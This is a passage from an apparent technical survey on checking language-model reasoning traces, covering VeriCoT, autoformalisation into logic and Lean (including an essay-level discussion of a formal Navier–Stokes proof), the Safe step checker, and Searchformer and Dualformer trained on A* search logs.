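VeriCoT passes far more traces than the other methods. Its precision is not always the highest, though some of the other methods' figures are based on very few traces. For example, only two tax-law traces passed without generated premises.

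Precision here is the share of passing traces whose final answer was correct. Nobody checked whether the steps were right, so the share of passing traces with sound reasoning may differ from 94.1%. A correct answer is weak evidence for the steps before it, as the mathematical solutions of Xie and colleagues showed.

Even as a predictor of correct answers, VeriCoT's verdict is uneven. The published figures also determine how often the answer was right when the trace failed:

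| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right, trace passes | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Answer right, trace fails | 61% | 80% | 79% |

A pass is informative on ProofWriter, where sentences such as "If something is big then it visits the rabbit" are already close to logic. It is least informative on the biomedical questions, where the prose is most like ordinary writing. There a pass makes almost no difference, and with only about 86 passing traces, the small gap could easily be due to chance.

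Letting the model revise its failed traces made many more traces verifiable, raising the pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two.

### What the solver guarantees

The solver guarantees only that if the formal premises are true, the formula for every passing step is true. A language model divides the trace into steps, supplies the premises, and translates both into logic. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT therefore cannot guarantee that the original prose or the premises are correct.

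Without the premises, the pass rate on ProofWriter falls from 45.2% to 3.3%. The judge, a language model, rated between 83.9% and 93.0% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset, and about a fifth of them unnecessary. These ratings have the same weaknesses as when such judges grade prose steps directly. Still, a short list of explicit premises is easier to review than a long trace, and a tax lawyer could probably spot a bad premise quickly.

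When a step fails, the fault may be in the translation rather than the reasoning. *SymDiag* (2026) describes a later system that tries to distinguish these cases by encoding each step twice. If the encodings are incompatible, it flags the translation as suspect. A mistake common to both encodings would still go unnoticed.

### Sentences with more than one formula

Some sentences have no single correct translation. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give the example "Every student read a book", which can mean either of the following:

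- ∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x))): each student read some book, perhaps a different one.
- ∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x))): there is one book that all of them read.

Suppose a trace continues, "So there is a book they can all discuss." If discussing a book only requires having read it, this conclusion follows from the second formula but not the first, so the step's validity depends on which formula the translator happened to write.

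Such sentences are common even in datasets made for logic. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 275 entries from FOLIO, which people wrote, and 100 from MALLS, which GPT-4 generated. They counted a sentence as ambiguous if, with the vocabulary fixed, several formulas with different meanings were defensible. By this definition, 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries were ambiguous. These rates depend partly on judgment, since the two reviewers initially disagreed about ambiguity in 10.2% of the FOLIO cases and 13% of the MALLS cases. They found that about 42% of the reference formulas in each dataset were wrong. Correcting these formulas raised the measured accuracy of three language models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

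The choice of vocabulary further complicates translation. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Every student passed some exam". One translation uses separate predicates for exams and for passing them, while another uses the single predicate PassedSomeExam(x). Both are defensible, but the second cannot express which exam a student passed. A solver also treats the predicates as unrelated symbols, so it cannot detect that the two formulas were meant to express the same thing. The survey therefore recommends fixing the vocabulary in advance.

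### Comparing a sentence with a formula

A solver can compare two formulas φ and ψ in the same vocabulary by checking whether ¬(φ ↔ ψ) is satisfiable, that is, whether any situation makes one true and the other false. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent. For the two readings about students, the solver might return a class of two in which each student read a different book. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) uses this test, and so does most of the work from 2026.

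But a solver cannot compare a formula with a sentence, so every test of a translation needs either a second formula or a reader. The same problem arises in translating mathematical prose into Lean. Methods for testing translations differ mainly in where they get the second formula.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) checks translations into logic with a round trip. A language model translates a sentence into logic, translates the formula back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. On traffic and wildlife rules from Texas, the two formulas were equivalent for between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules before any repair, depending on the model and the legal code. A mismatch may come from an error in a later translation rather than in the first formula. The formulas can also match despite an error, because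 if the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the final formula will lack it too. A separate language model found a shift in meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed.

Hall and Eiers instead translate each sentence five times and compare every pair of translations. Of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, 12 produced formulas that were not equivalent. Two requirements set thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed on how to treat a flow of exactly 200. A language model then used these counterexamples to reword all 12 requirements until the five translations of each agreed. This is a good way to find ambiguities that a reader would overlook, but the agreed reading may not be the one the engineer intended, so the user still has to review the new wording.

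*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes a system that translates statements about Java programs into formulas. When two candidate formulas disagree, the system finds a concrete case that separates them and asks the programmer which outcome they meant. In the experiments, a program that knew the correct formula answered in place of the user. A reasoning trace has no such author to ask, and asking the model that wrote it only produces more prose.

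Clark and Katz use a hand-built grammar of English, rather than a language model, to judge whether a formula matches a sentence. The grammar derives the sentence's possible readings, and Z3 compares each of them with the formula. Their program certifies the formula if it matches a reading, rejects it if a complete search finds no match, and otherwise abstains. On 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a subtly wrong formula, it made no mistakes, while the best language-model judge scored 74.4%. The judges were small models, so the comparison probably overstates the grammar's advantage.

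When Clark and Katz required a certificate for every sentence in a ProofWriter problem, the program answered only 25.5% of the questions, although all of those answers were right. The grammar also allows readings that people would hardly ever intend, so the program certified "no A is P" as a translation of sentences of the form "Some A is not P". And because a formula has to match only one reading, the program would certify either formula for "Every student read a book", whichever one makes the rest of the argument work.

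## Translating mathematical prose into Lean: the Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematics is a more promising subject for autoformalisation than tax law or biomedicine, because its terms have exact definitions and many of these already exist in Lean. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, both as a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean. The Lean version proves the theorem, but its argument differs from the paper's, so it does not show that the paper's argument is correct.

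### What Lean guarantees

A Lean file states a theorem in a formal language and then proves it. The lines below prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. This small theorem comes from *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), a paper on how translations into Lean go wrong.

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
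  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The first two lines are the statement. The third factorises the polynomial, and `ring`, a procedure for algebraic identities, proves that the factorisation is correct. The fourth substitutes the factorised form, and the last uses the fact that a square times a non-negative number is non-negative. Procedures like `ring` only construct proofs. A small program, the kernel, then checks every inference, so a bug in `ring` alone would not make Lean accept a false identity.

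If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the proof uses the keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing argument, or adds axioms of its own. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list everything a proof assumes. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a formal proof that the Navier–Stokes equations have solutions in a weaker sense, assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

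People still have to check the theorem's statement. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues, but the theorem fits on one line, and a reader who trusts the kernel can skip the rest. A theorem about fluids needs more care because its statement depends on definitions of terms such as smoothness and energy. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of famous problems, includes tests that show why certain formulations are unsuitable.

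### A wrong proof that passes

Bastounis and colleagues also give a wrong proof of the theorem about the polynomial. It claims that the roots are −1, with multiplicity two, and 1, with multiplicity one, so that

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)².

The argument is that the polynomial is non-negative because both factors are. But at x = 0 the left side of the factorisation is 1 and the right side is −1, so the factorisation is false. The factor x − 1 is also negative there.

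A user asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model worked out the correct multiplicities and returned a valid proof of the theorem. If it had kept the factorisation from the text, `ring` would have failed and Lean would have reported an error at the faulty step. Because the file compiled, a user who looked only at the result would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

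The example separates two tasks that both go by the name of autoformalisation. In the first, the theorem is already in Lean, and a model has to produce a formal proof of it with the help of a prose proof. In the second, the model has to translate the text itself, so that every definition, lemma and argument keeps its meaning. Only the second task tests the prose, but most systems use the success criterion of the first. Their procedure is roughly this:

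1. The model writes a Lean proof, using the prose as a guide.
2. Lean checks whether it proves the theorem.
3. If it does, the procedure ends. If not, the model revises the proof and returns to step 2.

No part of this procedure compares the Lean proof with the prose. If the prose contains a false step, a faithful translation of that step can never compile, so the procedure can end only when the model departs from the text. This helps someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it removes the evidence of the error for someone who wants to check the prose.

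Translation can omit a correct argument in the same way. The second example claims that for a symmetric matrix A with entries aᵢⱼ, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. The prose proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal and obtains a sum of squared eigenvalues. The model's Lean proof, also correct, skips the change of basis and uses aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ to write the trace directly as the sum of all aᵢⱼ², so Lean did not check the argument in the prose.

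Translating the finished Lean proof back into English would not establish that it matches the original prose, because someone would still have to check that the two English versions mean the same thing. Translating prose into first-order logic and back has the same problem.

### The paper and its Lean files

The Navier–Stokes equations relate the velocity u of a fluid to its pressure p, its viscosity ν and an outside force f:

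∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,  ∇·u = 0.

The first equation is Newton's second law for a fluid, and the second is the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a motion that starts smoothly can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that it can. For every positive viscosity, some smooth force confined to a bounded region sets a resting fluid in motion so that its top speed grows without limit as t approaches 1, while its kinetic energy stays bounded.

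OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal model, running as about 10,000 agents at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), an essay written soon afterwards, reports that the paper has 166 pages and the Lean proof 616,000 lines. At that point, nobody had publicly reported reading the whole paper. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. This confidence is justified, but it does not automatically extend to the paper itself.

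OpenAI's wording is compatible with this distinction. The company's description of its Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, refers to formalisations of the "results presented in" the paper. It gives the main formal theorem as the official prize statement, that for some smooth initial data and force, no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* went further, describing the files as a formalisation of the argument.

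Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the paper with their closest counterparts in Lean, and neither matched. The first concerns a smooth function F of two periodic variables whose average is zero. Let N be the operator (√2 − 1)∂₁ + ∂₂, and let N⁻¹F be the function with average zero that N turns into F. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions, with constants Cₘ and Kₘ that don't depend on F, are:

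- paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean estimate is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F. The difference comes from the proofs. Both write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and count powers of |k|:

| | Paper | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Size of wave k, from the derivatives of F | \|k\|^−(m+4) | \|k\|^−(m+5) |
| Factor from applying N⁻¹ | \|k\| | \|k\| |
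| Factor from taking m derivatives | \|k\|^m | \|k\|^m |
| Result | \|k\|^−3 | \|k\|^−4 |

In two dimensions, the sum over all k is finite if the exponent is below −2, so it converges with either count. The paper's estimate looks correct, but Lean has not verified it, and a mathematician who cited it as machine-checked would be mistaken. The theorem is unaffected. F is smooth, so a fifth derivative is always available, which is presumably why the rest of the Lean proof could use the weaker estimate.

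The second mismatch occurs in a proof that two solutions to the same problem must coincide. Both versions bound a term that involves the pressure. The paper's bound depends only on the local size of the difference between the two solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on the gradient of that difference, and the paper's bound does not follow from the Lean one. The paper cites a theorem about the Riesz transforms, which are operators, on the function space L^(3/2). The Lean proof instead uses the corresponding fact for L², which is much easier to prove. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time and the paper's holds only at almost every time.

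Two examples are enough to show that the Lean files do not check the paper line by line, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the paper remains unchecked. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the prose is wrong. They told GPT-6 Astra Ultra what they suspected when they asked it for discrepancies, although they also compared the texts by hand. They warn that this kind of verification may offer no confidence in the prose. That seems too pessimistic here, because a verified lemma that differs from the paper's by one derivative leaves much less room for error than no lemma at all. However, readers cannot tell which parts of the paper have such a close counterpart until they compare the texts themselves.

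A list pairing each numbered statement in the paper with an equivalent one in Lean would help. Lean would then verify every lemma on the list, even where its proof differed from the paper's. Mensfelt and colleagues point out that many applications need equivalence between individual statements, not just between whole texts.

Even when a theorem is certain, the prose matters to mathematicians because they read proofs to learn why a result holds and to reuse the methods. Gamburd accepts Lean's certificate but argues that it shows only that "the route is not blocked". He contrasts this proof with a related one by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who also used machine assistance and Lean. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of the related proof to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call.

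### Translating whole texts

Attempts at the second, harder task have gone badly so far. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. One examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another found that the proved parts of an algebraic geometry text were exactly those already in Lean's main library. Meta had tested whether its translations were faithful, but mainly by using other AI systems.

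Bastounis and colleagues argue that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. In their example, a textbook lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, with whole-number coefficients. For a particular e, the author defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which

pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if nₑ exists. Two simple equations show both possibilities:

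| Equation | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | nₑ | rₑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² − n = 0 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | no solution | 2 | 1/3 |
| x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | does not exist | undefined |

In the second row, (n, 0) is a solution for every n, so the author defines nothing. A faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the text. But Lean's usual function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets nₑ = 0 and rₑ = 1, and Lean correctly confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. The file compiles, although the number it describes is not in the textbook.

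No program can detect all such cases. The halting problem is to decide whether a given computer program eventually stops, and no algorithm solves it for every program. Deciding whether one equation of this kind has a solution is equally hard in general. A hypothetical device that answered every halting question could test n = 0, then n = 1, and so on. It would find nₑ if it existed, but if every equation had a solution, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method avoids this when there are at least nine unknowns x₁, …, xₖ. The problem is as hard as deciding whether a program stops on every possible input, which remains undecidable even with the device.

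They then build harder versions by adding more layers of "there is a number such that" and "for all numbers". Each new layer makes the problem unsolvable for a more powerful device, and layers can be added without limit. In this sense they call faithful autoformalisation harder than any computational problem.

This worst-case result rules out a program that gives the right verdict on every possible text, but it does not show that difficult texts are common. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, despite the halting problem. Mathematicians normally show that a number exists before they define it, so a referee would send the example back to its author. The result also assumes that the translator must either translate a text or declare it untranslatable. A translator that may abstain could require a proof that nₑ exists and stop if none is given. Lean's `Nat.find`, which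 returns the smallest natural number with a given property, requires such a proof as an input.

The "ambiguity" here concerns only whether an expression refers to anything, unlike the ambiguity of "Every student read a book", which has two sensible meanings. For ordinary papers, the default value of 0 is probably a much greater practical danger than undecidability, because it lets a missing assumption pass unnoticed.

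### Checking single steps: Safe

The false factorisation would have been harder to hide if a system had asked Lean about that step alone. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, introduced a system that works in this way. It applies to model-written solutions of mathematical problems and proceeds as follows:

1. A language model divides the solution into steps.
2. For each step, GPT-4o either decides that no check is necessary or writes a Lean theorem. The theorem takes earlier information as assumptions and the step's claim as its conclusion.
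3. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, makes up to 16 attempts to prove it.
4. The step receives one of four labels: no check needed, not formalised, proved, or not proved.

In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% reduction, and the step gives the original price as $36. The Lean theorem assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, and Lean confirms the answer. But GPT-4o had to turn "60% off" into the factor 0.4. If the solution and the translation had both used 0.6, Lean would have confirmed an original price of $24 instead.

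A Lean translation can also omit the reason given for a step. Another solution includes the claim that |x + 4|·|x − 1| + |x + 4|·|x + 5| vanishes exactly when x = −4, with the explanation that the sizes of the other two factors make no difference. Lean proves the equivalence, but the theorem omits the explanation, which is misleading because the equivalence depends on the fact that x − 1 and x + 5 cannot both be zero.

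Liu and colleagues ran the system on solutions to 500 problems, with 43,652 steps in total. It produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 steps, or 70.6% (the paper reports 72.2%), and proved 25,017 of them, or 57% of all steps. A valid statement can still express the wrong claim. GPT-4o-mini rated 18.6% of the statements as poor matches for their steps, though a language model's ratings can be unreliable.

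A missing proof is even harder to interpret, because the step may be false, GPT-4o may have mistranslated it, or the prover may have stopped too soon. Safe has no label for a step that Lean has refuted. Proved steps came from solutions with a correct final answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps the prover failed to prove. The labels are therefore somewhat informative, but far too weak to justify rejecting a solution because of one unproved step.

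Liu and colleagues instead trained a very small neural network to predict from the sequence of labels whether the final answer is correct. They combined its score with that of a process reward model and used the result to choose among five solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Best of five, process reward model | Best of five, Lean labels only | Best of five, Safe | At least one of five correct |
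|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1 | 34.7 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 40.8 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 87.8 |

The Lean labels do surprisingly well for a signal with only four values per step. Adding them to the process reward model gains 0.6 to 2.7 points but requires roughly four to eight times as many model calls. As with VeriCoT, the measure is whether the chosen answer is correct, so the table does not show how often the system judged a step correctly.

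GPT-4o does not translate every step into Lean. It skips announcements, repetitions and summaries because they make no new claim, and the prompt also lets it skip steps it classifies as simple and intuitive, unless they are numerical operations. A false step can therefore go unchecked if GPT-4o classifies it as simple and intuitive.

Other steps make claims that are hard to state in Lean. Liu and colleagues name geometry and combinatorics as the main problem areas. Only 873 of the 30,809 statements concern geometry, where a step may depend on a figure or on the relative position of points. Another 9,414 concern combinatorics, but a formal statement about a counting problem may not capture the difficult part. For the step "There are 5! = 120 ways to seat the guests," the easiest theorem to write is 5! = 120, which Lean proves at once. Whether 5! is the right number to compute depends on whether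 the table is round, whether two guests must sit together, and any other seating conditions in the problem.

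## Searchformer: training a model from scratch on the record of a search algorithm

VeriCoT and Safe start with prose and then try to formalize it. Researchers can instead start by running an algorithm whose operations all have exact definitions, log what it does, and train a small model to write such logs itself. In *Beyond A\** (February 2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues did this at Meta with A\*, a path-finding algorithm from 1968, and called the resulting model Searchformer. Valmeekam and colleagues later used the same notation for their mazes.

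### How A* finds a shortest path

The grid below has a start S, a goal G and one wall. A cell's coordinates (x, y) give its column from the left and its row from the bottom, both counted from 0, so S is at (0, 0), the wall is at (1, 0) and G is at (2, 0). Each move goes one cell up, down, left or right.

```
y=2    .  .  .
y=1    .  .  .
y=0    S  #  G
   x=  0  1  2
```

A* keeps two lists. The open list holds cells that it has reached but not yet explored from, and the closed list holds cells that it has finished with. It ranks each open cell n by

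f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start by the best route found so far, and h(n), the heuristic, is an estimate of the moves still to come. For mazes, the usual estimate is the Manhattan distance, which counts the columns and rows between the cell and the goal and ignores walls:

h(n) = |x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|.

At each step, A* takes the open cell with the smallest f, moves it to the closed list and puts its free neighbours on the open list. If a neighbour is already on the open list and the new route to it is shorter, A* lowers its g. The search ends when A* moves the goal to the closed list.

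| Cell closed | g + h = f | Cells added to the open list | Left on the open list |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 + 2 = 2 | (0, 1) with f = 4 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 + 3 = 4 | (0, 2) with f = 6; (1, 1) with f = 4 | (0, 2), (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | (1, 2) with f = 6; (2, 1) with f = 4 | (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | (2, 2) with f = 6; (2, 0) with f = 4 | (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 0) |
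| (2, 0) | 4 + 0 = 4 | none, since this is the goal | (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 2) |

The path has four moves: up, right, right, down. No shorter path exists, because any other route would have to pass through one of the three cells still open. Each has f = 6, so a route through it takes at least six moves, since walls can only make a route longer than the Manhattan distance.

The same argument works for any maze. Suppose a route of length C were shorter than the one A* returned. When A* closed the goal, at least one cell on that route was not yet closed. The first such cell was on the open list, with a g no larger than its distance along the route and an h no larger than the distance left. Its f was therefore at most C, less than the goal's f, so A* would have taken this cell first.

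This argument assumes that A* has already found a shortest path to every closed cell. That holds if the heuristic is consistent, meaning that h(n) ≤ 1 + h(n′) for any two neighbouring cells n and n′. The Manhattan distance is consistent because a single move changes it by exactly one.

### One meaning for every line

Searchformer's training data has one line for each cell that A* puts on the open list ("create") and one for each cell that it moves to the closed list ("close"). The plan follows. For the small grid, the text is:

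```
create 0 0 c0 c2
close  0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3
close  0 1 c1 c3
create 0 2 c2 c4
create 1 1 c2 c2
close  1 1 c2 c2
create 1 2 c3 c3
create 2 1 c3 c1
close  2 1 c3 c1
create 2 2 c4 c2
create 2 0 c4 c0
close  2 0 c4 c0
plan 0 0
plan 0 1
plan 1 1
plan 2 1
plan 2 0
```

The two plain numbers are the coordinates x and y, and the two with a "c" are the costs g and h. So "create 1 1 c2 c2" means that A* puts cell (1, 1) on the open list, two moves from the start and an estimated two from the goal.

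Each line has only one reading because the first token gives the operation and each number's position gives its role. The maze and the earlier lines then determine whether the line is right. "create 1 1 c2 c3" would be wrong because the Manhattan distance from (1, 1) to the goal is 2, not 3. "create 1 0 c1 c1" would be wrong because that cell is a wall. "close 0 2 c2 c4" would be wrong if it came straight after "create 1 1 c2 c2", because (1, 1) is open and has a smaller f.

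An A* trace also never retracts an earlier line, as DeepSeek-R1 does with "But wait" in its puzzle trace. A* often stops pursuing a route, but the line that put a cell on the open list is still a true record of what happened.

The lines do not name the cell from which A* reached a new one. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* that such a log does not, in general, determine the solution without extra bookkeeping. In a maze, the missing cell can be inferred because new cells always follow the "close" line of the cell they were reached from. Opedal and colleagues work with logical proofs, where a conclusion can depend on several earlier statements, so they write the premises and the rule into every step.

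The same maze can have several correct traces, even though each line of a trace has only one meaning. In the example, three of the closed cells each add two new cells, and A* may list either one first, so this small grid has eight valid traces. In larger mazes, several open cells often have the same f, and A* may close any of them first.

### Models, data and results

Lehnert and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences that consist of a problem description (the prompt), the A* trace and the plan. For comparison, they trained models of the same design on the prompt and the plan alone. The maze models had 15, 46 or 175 million parameters. The mazes had up to 30×30 cells, of which 30–50% were walls, and the smallest training sets contained 50,000 mazes.

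The second task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one wrong push can make it unsolvable. The boards were 7×7 with two boxes. The heuristic summed the Manhattan distances from each box to the nearest dock. Some of the A* logs ran to almost 100,000 tokens, and the researchers kept only sequences of up to 10,000 tokens.

On mazes, the models trained with traces did much better when training data was scarce or the mazes were large. *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from Meta, reports results for models with 15 million parameters and 100,000 training examples. The table shows the share of mazes for which at least one of 64 attempts contained a shortest path.

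| Maze | Trained on plans only | Trained on traces and plans | Average trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 72.0% | 94.6% | 495 |
| 20×20 | 56.3% | 98.3% | 851 |
| 25×25 | 39.7% | 95.2% | 1,208 |
| 30×30 | 30.0% | 93.3% | 1,538 |

The advantage in Sokoban was smaller. Lehnert and colleagues tested 200 new puzzles, again with 64 attempts at each:

| Training data | Parameters | Puzzles with an optimal plan |
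|---|---|---|
| plans only | 45 million | 86.8% ± 0.3 |
| traces and plans | 45 million | 90.8% ± 1.6 |
| traces and plans, then three rounds of shortening (Searchformer) | 45 million | 93.7% ± 1.6 |
| plans only | 175 million | 90.0% ± 0.8 |
| traces and plans | 175 million | 93.2% ± 1.0 |
| plans only | about 750 million | 92.2% ± 1.2 |

Given the margins of error, the small Searchformer and the largest plan-only model performed about equally well. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they were never a practical advance in path-finding, since ordinary solvers handle such puzzles easily. The setup has stayed more relevant because a program can check traces of this kind.

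### What the researchers scored

Lehnert and colleagues did little of this checking themselves. In one maze experiment, they ran A* with fixed rules for breaking ties and ordering new cells, so each maze had exactly one correct trace. They counted an output as correct only if it matched the A* output token for token, which is a stricter test of the trace than validity requires. The models trained on traces passed this test on more than 90% of the test mazes, often over thousands of tokens. But an output with a perfect plan and one wrong token in the trace failed, just like an output with a useless plan, so the score doesn't measure how often a correct plan followed an invalid trace.

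In the other experiments, A* broke ties at random, so there was no single reference trace. The researchers extracted the plan from each output and scored it "regardless of" the trace before it. Checking the traces too would have required a program that replays each line and accepts any legal order, and they report no such check for either table above or for any of the shortened traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues later checked the original Searchformer model's traces, they found that the correctness of a plan did not reliably match the validity of its trace.

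### Did Searchformer search better than A*?

The best-known claim about Searchformer is that it finds optimal Sokoban plans with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program that produced its training data. To get there, Lehnert and colleagues took the 45-million-parameter model trained on Sokoban traces and repeated the following procedure three times:

1. The model writes 32 outputs for each training puzzle.
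2. If the shortest of them ends in an optimal plan and is shorter than the training sequence for that puzzle, it replaces that sequence. Otherwise the old sequence stays.
3. The model trains on the new dataset for another 10,000 steps.

After the third round, the traces that led to optimal plans were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. Lehnert and colleagues concluded that the model had discovered a more efficient way to search.

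Kambhampati and colleagues call this claim questionable if taken literally, because A* is provably optimal. The relevant guarantee concerns the amount of work A* does. Opedal and colleagues explain that, if the heuristic is consistent, no algorithm with the same heuristic information can reach the goal by taking fewer items off the open list. A* also guarantees a shortest path, but that alone would not prevent another algorithm from finding equally short paths with less work.

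Even this result does not refute Lehnert and colleagues, because a trained network may use better information than the heuristic provides. The Sokoban heuristic measures only how far the boxes are from the docks. It leaves much room for improvement because it omits the walls and every step the worker takes to get behind a box. The order in which A* breaks ties can also affect the length of a run, and a model could learn which choices tend to make it shorter.

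The more serious problem is that a "search step" in this comparison is a token of text, and nobody checked whether the shorter text still recorded a search. In the 3×3 example, the trace without the plan has 65 tokens. Deleting the lines that create (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 2) leaves 50 tokens and the same plan. This makes the trace 23% shorter but doesn't improve the search, because A* would have had to examine those three cells to find out that they were less promising. Step 2 of the procedure tests only the plan and the length, so it favors such omissions as much as a better heuristic or a lucky tie-break. Any of these could account for the 26.8%, and the only way to distinguish them is to replay the traces.

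The size of the saving also depends on which outputs count. Lehnert and colleagues compared lengths only where the model had found an optimal plan. They report that when it found a longer plan instead, its traces were longer than those of A*. Su and colleagues averaged over all outputs, on 1,000 puzzles, and found a much smaller change:

| Sokoban model | Average trace length in tokens |
|---|---|
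| before shortening | 3,600 |
| after round 1 | 3,785 |
| after round 2 | 3,507 |
| after round 3 | 3,283 |

By this measure, three rounds shortened the traces by about 9%, although the first round made them longer. This measure compares the traces with those of the original model rather than A*, but Lehnert and colleagues found that the original model's traces were the same length as A*'s when it solved a puzzle optimally.

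Even with fewer tokens, Searchformer would not necessarily need less computation than A*, because it has to run a network with 45 million parameters for each token, while A* needs only a few additions and comparisons for each entry in its lists. A* always finds a shortest solution if there is one, whereas Searchformer failed to find one in about 6% of the puzzles even with 64 attempts. The experiment does show that a model can learn to write less before a plan without the plans getting worse.

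### Dualformer: traces with parts removed

Su and colleagues shortened the traces directly. Their model, Dualformer, trained on the same kind of A* records, but the training program randomly removed parts of them at one of four levels:

| Level | What the program removes | What remains of "create 1 1 c2 c2" and "close 1 1 c2 c2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all "close" lines | create 1 1 c2 c2 |
| 2 | the costs as well | create 1 1 |
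| 3 | 30% of the "create" lines as well, chosen at random | create 1 1, or nothing |
| 4 | the whole trace | nothing |

For mazes, the program left the trace complete 45% of the time. Dualformer found a shortest path in at least one of 64 attempts on 97.6% of 30×30 mazes, compared with 93.3% for the model trained on complete traces. Its traces averaged 854 tokens, compared with 1,538 for the other model. Like Lehnert and colleagues, the researchers scored only the plans.

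Kambhampati and colleagues count Dualformer as evidence that wrong traces can improve performance, because removing steps destroys the meaning of the trace. This is a little too strong for the first level, where every remaining line is still a true statement about a cell and its costs. But because the model trains on a mix of all the levels, no rule specifies which lines a trace must contain. If a "close" line is missing from Dualformer's output, a checker cannot determine whether the model made an error or imitated a shortened example. The result still shows that the model did not need the complete record to produce good plans.

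### Stream of Search: counting errors

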